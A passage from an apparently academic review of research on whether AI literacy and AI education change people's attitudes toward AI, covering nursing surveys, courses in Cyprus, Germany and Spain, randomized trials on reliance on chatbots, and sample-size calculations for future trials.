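These researchers measured literacy and attitude without changing what people knew, so several processes could connect the two. Learning about AI may make people like it, or people who like AI may use it more and learn from that. A person's job, schooling or general knowledge could also affect both literacy and attitude.

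Researchers have assumed different causal orders. Zeng and colleagues assume that literacy shapes attitudes, partly by raising self-efficacy. *AI literacy as a potential mediator between attitude and self-efficacy*, a study of intensive-care nurses, assumes that attitudes shape literacy. Bewersdorff, Hornberger and colleagues (2025), in *AI advocates and cautious critics*, treat both attitudes and literacy as sources of self-efficacy among 1,465 students. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* places attitudes before anxiety, whereas Satmaz and Adıyaman place anxiety before attitudes.

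A survey conducted at one time cannot show which order is right, because a model that connects all three variables reproduces their correlations exactly in any order. Among the Chinese nurses, literacy correlated at .684 with self-efficacy, self-efficacy at .567 with attitude, and literacy at .549 with attitude. About 45% of the link between literacy and attitude passes through self-efficacy if literacy comes first, and about 57% does if attitude comes first.

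The studies based on tests have the same weakness. Tully and colleagues acknowledge that they measured literacy without changing it, and they call for research on whether AI education affects receptivity. They also warn that teaching the public about AI could make it less appealing. This is possible, but their data show only that people who already know more about AI are less keen on it. Adjusting for general knowledge helps to rule out one other explanation, but a 20-question quiz measures general knowledge imperfectly, so it may still account for part of the link.

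Some results from the nursing surveys suggest that literacy is not the main cause of differences in attitude. In the study of maternal and child health nurses, experienced nurses who teach others scored only 0.13 standard deviations higher than interns on self-rated literacy, but 0.40 standard deviations higher on the GAAIS total. Something other than literacy, such as age or position, must account for most of the gap in attitude.

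The results on training support the same conclusion. Nurses with professional AI training rated their literacy 2.6 points higher than nurses with none, but the two groups had about the same GAAIS total. If literacy affected attitudes as strongly as the correlation of .549 implies, the trained nurses should have scored about 1.7 points higher. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.5 points lower for the trained nurses to just under 1.7 points higher. However, the nurses were not randomly assigned to training, and the trained nurses may have differed from the others beforehand.

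## Does teaching people about AI change their attitudes?

To find out whether learning about AI changes attitudes, researchers have to teach people and measure their attitudes before and afterwards. Surveys of what people already know cannot show this, and Satmaz and Adıyaman call for experiments to follow up their own survey research. Several teams have now run courses and trials, although few used the GAAIS and many had no comparison group.

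### The "AI in Everyday Life" course

In *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence*, Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues (2026) gave all 20 GAAIS statements to people taking a free online course for the general public. The Open University of Cyprus ran the course in Greek and English from April to June 2025.

The course had eight units, starting with an introduction and a unit on how AI applications work, then covering trustworthy AI, machine learning, computer vision, language, search and personalization. Each unit had one or two videos of 10 to 15 minutes, a quiz, an assignment and a live session of about an hour. For the assignments, participants listed AI applications they had used, chose one and judged whether it deserved their trust. The course covered both the uses of AI and risks such as bias and loss of privacy.

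Of the 343 people who registered, 169 earned a certificate by finishing the assignments, the quizzes and both questionnaires. They were unusually well educated (72% held a master's degree), and a third worked in education. They rated their own AI literacy on the 12 AILS statements, this time on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows their average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Before | After | Effect size |
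|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated AI literacy | 3.782 (.431) | 4.060 (.368) | 0.69 |
| Positive subscale | 3.793 (.454) | 3.871 (.476) | 0.17 |
| Negative subscale, as published | 2.729 (.511) | 2.760 (.597) | 0.06 |

Kasinidou and colleagues' Negative scores run in the opposite direction from Schepman and Rodway's, so a higher score means a more negative attitude. The average for the statement that organisations use AI unethically rose from 3.663 to 3.805, which the researchers describe as more agreement, whereas reverse-scoring would have made it fall. The published averages for the eight negative statements also combine to exactly 2.729, the initial Negative score, so the researchers did not reverse any of them. With Schepman and Rodway's scoring, the Negative score fell from 3.271 to 3.240, a slight increase in worry that chance could easily produce (p = .43).

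### How large the changes were

The effect sizes in the table divide each change by the typical standard deviation of the two sets of scores. For the Positive subscale, that is .078 / .465, or 0.17, enough to move an average participant from the 50th to about the 57th percentile of the group's original scores. The change is equivalent to each person moving up one step on one of the 12 positive statements. The effect size for self-rated literacy was four times as large, enough to move an average participant to about the 75th percentile.

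Attitudes changed less than we would expect from the surveys. If the correlation of .55 that Koch and colleagues found were entirely due to literacy's effect on attitudes, a gain of 0.69 in literacy would have raised positive attitudes by about 0.38, more than twice the actual change.

The estimate of 0.17 is also imprecise. The published test result implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.32, so the true change could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

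Kasinidou and colleagues also tested every statement separately. Agreement rose most clearly with the statements that AI is exciting (4.243 to 4.414) and that the respondent is interested in using it in daily life (4.189 to 4.349). The published p-values for single statements are probably half what they should be, because the researchers seem to have used a one-sided test for them. A test statistic of about 2.16 has a p-value of .031 for the whole Positive subscale but .016 for the statement about beneficial applications.

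This matters most for the statement about unethical use, the only negative one that changed significantly. Its two-sided p-value is about .033, and with eight negative statements to test, at least one would reach that level by chance roughly a quarter of the time. A real change is still plausible, since the course had a unit on ethics and trustworthy AI.

### What a course without a comparison group cannot rule out

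The participants chose to take this course and already had favourable views of AI when it began. A course that makes interested volunteers slightly more positive may not improve the attitudes of people who dislike AI, or may confirm their dislike.

Half of those who registered did not finish. The published before and after averages appear to come from the same 169 people, so a change in who answered would not explain the difference between them. But people who became disenchanted with AI may have been more likely to leave. Kasinidou and colleagues asked the dropouts why they left, and most of the 13 who replied said they had been too busy.

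Participants may also have wanted to please their teachers, who ran the evaluation. Participants had to complete both questionnaires to get their certificate. After two months on a course, people may prefer to report that it helped, especially when rating their own knowledge.

Public opinion may also have shifted while the course was running. In the Swiss surveys, acceptance of AI decisions fell by about an eighth of a standard deviation in 17 months. At that pace, opinion would shift by about 0.02 standard deviations in three months, too little to matter. But a popular new product or a scandal could change attitudes much faster.

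The test result for the Positive subscale implies that a typical participant's score rose or fell by almost half a point, six times the average increase. This is about the same as the typical change estimated earlier for people who had received no teaching, so most of the individual changes were probably ordinary fluctuation, in addition to a small average increase.

### Training for teachers and nurses

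*Teacher training in the age of AI* (Lademann, Henze and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a four-week online course for German schoolteachers, who attended a webinar, completed a module on using chatbots in class and wrote a lesson plan with the help of AI. The study measured AI literacy with a 30-question knowledge test instead of relying on self-ratings. The average score among 291 teachers rose from 13.15 to 15.13 correct answers, an effect size of 0.37.

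The researchers also asked 436 teachers to rate their agreement with eight statements on a scale from 0 to 3. The table shows four of the statements.

| Statement | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel well prepared to use AI in my teaching | 1.03 | 2.28 | 1.65 |
| AI offers an opportunity to support students | 2.39 | 2.67 | 0.50 |
| AI in schools is more of a threat than an opportunity | 0.98 | 1.37 | 0.42 |
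| AI will replace teachers in the future | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Teachers' ratings of how prepared they felt to teach rose more than four times as much as their test scores. This is another sign that self-ratings exaggerate what people learn, though being prepared to teach is not the same as knowing about AI in general.

After the course, teachers agreed more strongly that AI is an opportunity and also that it is more of a threat. Lademann and colleagues suggest that teachers became better at judging the risks. They also conclude that the course moderated existing fears, but their results do not support this, because teachers agreed more strongly with both statements about fears.

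Careless answering could explain part of the increase in fear. The standard deviation of answers to the threat statement doubled, from 0.57 to 1.14, so some teachers changed their answers a lot. Most of the eight statements are favourable to AI, and a teacher in a hurry might have ticked "strongly agree" for every statement. If 9% of teachers had done this after the course, and the rest had not changed their minds, it would account for all of the increase in the belief that AI will replace teachers and just under half of the increase in the belief that it is a threat.

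*Fostering AI literacy in pre-service teachers* (2025) covers a shorter course, an eight-hour training session for trainee primary teachers in Spain. Awareness of AI and general attitudes toward it improved, but trust in the organisations and policies that govern AI did not change significantly. Sixty trainees answered the first questionnaire and 48 answered the second. Both questionnaires were anonymous, so the researchers could not match each trainee's answers. If the 12 who left had scored half a standard deviation below the others on the first questionnaire, the average would have risen by 0.1 standard deviations without anyone changing their mind.

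*Orientation Sessions Regarding Application of Artificial Intelligence in Obstetric Nursing* reports on nursing students at two Egyptian universities who attended sessions on AI in obstetrics. The share who supported using AI in the field rose from 44.6% to 64.2% at Ain Shams University and from 40.3% to 52.3% at Beni Suef University. These are large changes, but both groups attended the sessions, so the results don't show what would have happened without them. The question also concerned only one use of AI, and sessions on that use should affect support for it more than general attitudes toward AI.

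Some courses use AI to teach another subject. In *The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course*, trainee teachers became more accepting of AI, but their anxiety about it did not change. The meta-analysis by Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice Education*, combines 16 studies of AI-assisted nursing courses, but only two measured attitudes toward AI. Both found more positive attitudes among students who had used AI, with effect sizes of 0.69 and 1.39. Those students had used AI tools for days or weeks, so practice may have mattered more than learning how AI works.

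Favourable views of AI rose in all the courses that measured them. Worries did not fall in any of the three courses that reported them separately. They barely changed in Cyprus, rose among the German teachers and stayed the same among the trainee teachers who used AI. This fits the surveys of self-rated literacy, in which knowledge was closely linked to hopes and only weakly to worries.

### Trials with a comparison group

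In *Engagement modes and attitude polarization toward AI*, Duan, Ma'rof and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 132 undergraduates in northern China to learn about AI in one of three ways for six weeks. One group took an online course with lectures and tutors, another had weekly moderated discussions, and the third chose what to read and watch from a list.

The researchers measured attitudes with eight GAAIS statements, five positive and three negative. They defined polarization as the distance between a student's attitude and the neutral value of 3. The table shows how this distance changed.

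| Way of learning | After six weeks | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Online course | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Moderated discussion | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Independent research | +0.22 | +0.19 |

Views became more moderate among students who took the course and more extreme among those who did their own research. The two groups differed by 0.37 points, about one standard deviation of the changes. Random assignment makes it likely that the way of learning caused this difference. But every group learned something about AI, so the trial cannot show how they would compare with students who received no teaching.

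The trial also does not show whether students came to like AI more. A student whose score went from 2 to 4 would count as unchanged, because both scores are one point from neutral. A score near 3 also does not necessarily mean a moderate view, since a student who is torn about AI could get the same score as one who is indifferent.

Duan and colleagues give the standard deviation of the students' initial attitudes as 0.86 in one place and 0.20 in another. If it was 0.86, a typical student started about 0.69 points from neutral, and the course reduced that distance by a fifth. If it was 0.20, the typical distance was 0.16, and the course would have had to make almost every student exactly neutral to produce the reported change.

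*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) shows how a result can mislead without a comparison group. In the study, 141 adults played the part of a language model going through its training, and 133 others did a different activity. The role-players rated their AI literacy about 0.58 standard deviations higher afterwards. Their average trust rating fell from 5.13 to 4.70, but trust also fell in the comparison group, from 4.91 to 4.54, so the role-play can account for only about 0.06 of the 0.43-point drop. The researchers suggest that trust fell in both groups because both activities discussed the limitations of AI.

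Trust and general attitude can also move in opposite directions. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026), 13 young adults designed chatbot features for mental health support during a two-day workshop. Their average score on the Short GAAIS-10 rose from 3.23 to 3.59, while their average trust score fell from 3.33 to 2.92. With so few people and no comparison group, this is only a hint, but the workshop may have made participants more enthusiastic about what AI could become and more wary of what it is now.

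### Trials that measured reliance and skill

Other researchers have tested whether teaching changes what people do with AI. These studies provide little evidence about attitudes, but they help show whether attitudes are a good measure of a course's success.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 final-year school pupils in Estonia eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the pupils read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, and the other 17 read only a short introduction.

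| | Full text | Short introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Accepted correct answers | 63.2% | 80.9% |

The difference in accepting wrong answers was not significant, but pupils who read the full text rejected significantly more correct answers (p = .025). They accepted 56% of ChatGPT's answers overall, while the other group accepted 68%. They were also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, scoring about 0.37 on d′, the measure used in the face-judging study, compared with 0.73 for the other group. These figures are rough because the groups were small. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce over-reliance, so the effect may depend on the text or the task.

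A longer and more practical lesson worked better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) taught French pupils aged 13 to 15 for two hours about how language models work and fail, and had them practise checking and improving prompts. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half of the prompts left out important information.

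Pupils who had attended the lesson accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. After accepting one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final answers scored slightly higher, with an average of 11.38 out of 20 compared with 10.29. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, not at random, so some of these differences may have existed before the lesson.

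The same pupils' attitudes barely changed. Their average rose by 0.11 on a four-point scale, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several measures. Only those who attended the workshop answered the questionnaire twice, so the increase cannot be compared with any change among the other pupils. Across all 116 pupils, the correlation between opinions about generative AI and the quality of their answers was .01. A researcher using only an attitude scale would have concluded that the workshop achieved almost nothing.

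### Does explaining AI make it less appealing?

After the Cyprus course, participants agreed more strongly that AI is exciting and that its abilities are impressive (from 4.219 to 4.337 for the second statement). These are the GAAIS statements closest to a sense of wonder, so the increases are some evidence against Tully and colleagues' view that AI loses its magic for people who understand it. If they are right, teaching should reduce AI's appeal.

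However, the course also introduced people to new uses of AI, which could have made AI more exciting even as it became less mysterious. The participants had also volunteered for eight units on AI, so they may be people who enjoy finding out how things work.

The role-play exercise in *Train Yourself as an LLM* focused more on how a language model is made, and it reduced trust barely more than the other activity did. This is also evidence against the prediction, although trusting AI is different from being amazed by it.

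In the Estonian experiment, pupils who had read that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text accepted fewer of its answers, which seems to support the prediction. But the text also included screenshots of ChatGPT's mistakes, which could by themselves have made pupils more cautious. The pupils were also solving maths puzzles, the kind of task for which Tully and colleagues found that more knowledgeable people were more willing to use AI.

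Neither Kasinidou and colleagues nor Puppart and Aru asked whether AI seemed magical, so their results cannot show whether teaching took that feeling away. A direct test would randomly assign people to either a lesson on how language models work, without warnings or advice, or an equally long lesson on another subject. Everyone would then say how magical AI seems, complete the GAAIS and choose between AI and a human for tasks such as writing a eulogy and checking a calculation. If the explanation is right, the lesson on language models should make people less willing to use AI for the eulogy but not for the calculation.

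### How large a trial would have to be

A trial needs enough people to detect the effect it is looking for. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the effect is real, the trial has an 80% chance of finding a significant result. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect size, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For an effect of 0.17, the formula gives 15.68 / 0.0289, or about 543, so a sensible target is 550 people per group. The trial would need almost 1,600 people per group if the true effect were 0.10, and about 175 if it were 0.30.

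The same formula shows the smallest effect that the existing trials could reliably have detected.

| Trial | People per group | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 19 and 17 | 0.94 |
| Duan and colleagues | 44 | 0.60 |
| Clerc and colleagues | 76 and 40 | 0.55 |
| *Train Yourself as an LLM* | 141 and 133 | 0.34 |

None of these trials could have reliably detected a change as small as the one in Cyprus. With 44 people per group, a trial would detect an effect of 0.17 only about one time in eight. A small trial that finds no change in attitudes therefore provides very little evidence about whether a small change occurred.

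Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by measuring attitudes before the course and adjusting for them, because much of the variation between people is there from the start. If the scores before and after correlate at .70, they need about half as many people, or 280 per group. But if half the participants drop out, as they did in Cyprus, the researchers would have to start with about 570 per group.

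Assigning whole classes also raises the number of participants needed, because students in the same class resemble each other. With classes of 26 and a correlation of just .02 between classmates, the trial would need 50% more.

Studies of this size are feasible. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Impacts of asynchronous learning modules on genAI competency in college students*, 758 students took short online modules on generative AI and 610 did not. The researchers measured knowledge, skills and confidence. If they had added the Short GAAIS-10 and assigned students individually, they could have detected an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations.

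Researchers could also add attitude questions to experiments that already have the right design. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people rated their general trust in AI, and then a randomly chosen group saw a warning before talking to an AI model that tried to change their views. People rated their trust again afterwards. Adding ten attitude statements before and after the conversation would take each person only a few minutes.

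### Should courses try to make people like AI more?

Some researchers consider a favourable attitude towards AI one of the aims of teaching about it. Lademann and colleagues argue that teachers need positive attitudes as well as knowledge, because schools will find it hard to introduce AI if teachers oppose it. Teachers who fear AI may also avoid learning about it, leaving pupils without guidance on the chatbots many of them already use. When such fear is unfounded, relieving it is part of good teaching.

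Some definitions of AI literacy include attitudes. *Fostering AI literacy in pre-service teachers* draws on a framework in which AI literacy has an emotional side, made up of attitudes, confidence and a sense of empowerment. It also cites a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that includes "future-ready attitudes". Under such definitions, asking whether literacy improves attitudes is partly circular, because a person with a poor attitude already counts as less literate.

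The opposing view is that a course should help people judge AI well, whether or not they end up liking it. Clerc and colleagues, who want pupils to stay in control when they use AI, cite earlier research in which pupils with more positive attitudes were worse at telling good prompts from poor ones. In the face-judging study, too, people with fewer concerns about AI were worse at deciding when to follow its guidance. Neither result proves that enthusiasm causes bad judgement, but both make it risky to treat enthusiasm as a sign that a course has worked.

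If a course teaches accurate facts about surveillance or biased hiring software, some people will reasonably become more worried. Lademann and colleagues accept this when they explain why agreement that AI is a threat increased. A course meant to improve attitudes would have a reason to leave such facts out. Course providers may also have commercial reasons. The platform that offered the German course has its own AI assistant, which teachers could use for their lesson plans, so favourable attitudes are good for its business.

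The two views differ less for teachers than for the general public. Teachers may have to use AI in their work, so it is reasonable to help them feel comfortable with it, as schools do for new staff in a laboratory. The public also has to decide, as citizens, how much AI they want, so a course that pushes them toward one answer resembles a campaign.

People can also judge AI well without being neutral about it, which is a problem for the polarization measure of Duan and colleagues. A student who believes that chatbots never make mistakes should become more worried, and one who believes that AI will replace every nurse within a year should become less worried. If a course succeeds with both, the average GAAIS score may not change. Researchers would need to ask about specific beliefs as well as attitudes, and check whether the people whose beliefs were furthest from the evidence changed the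 most.
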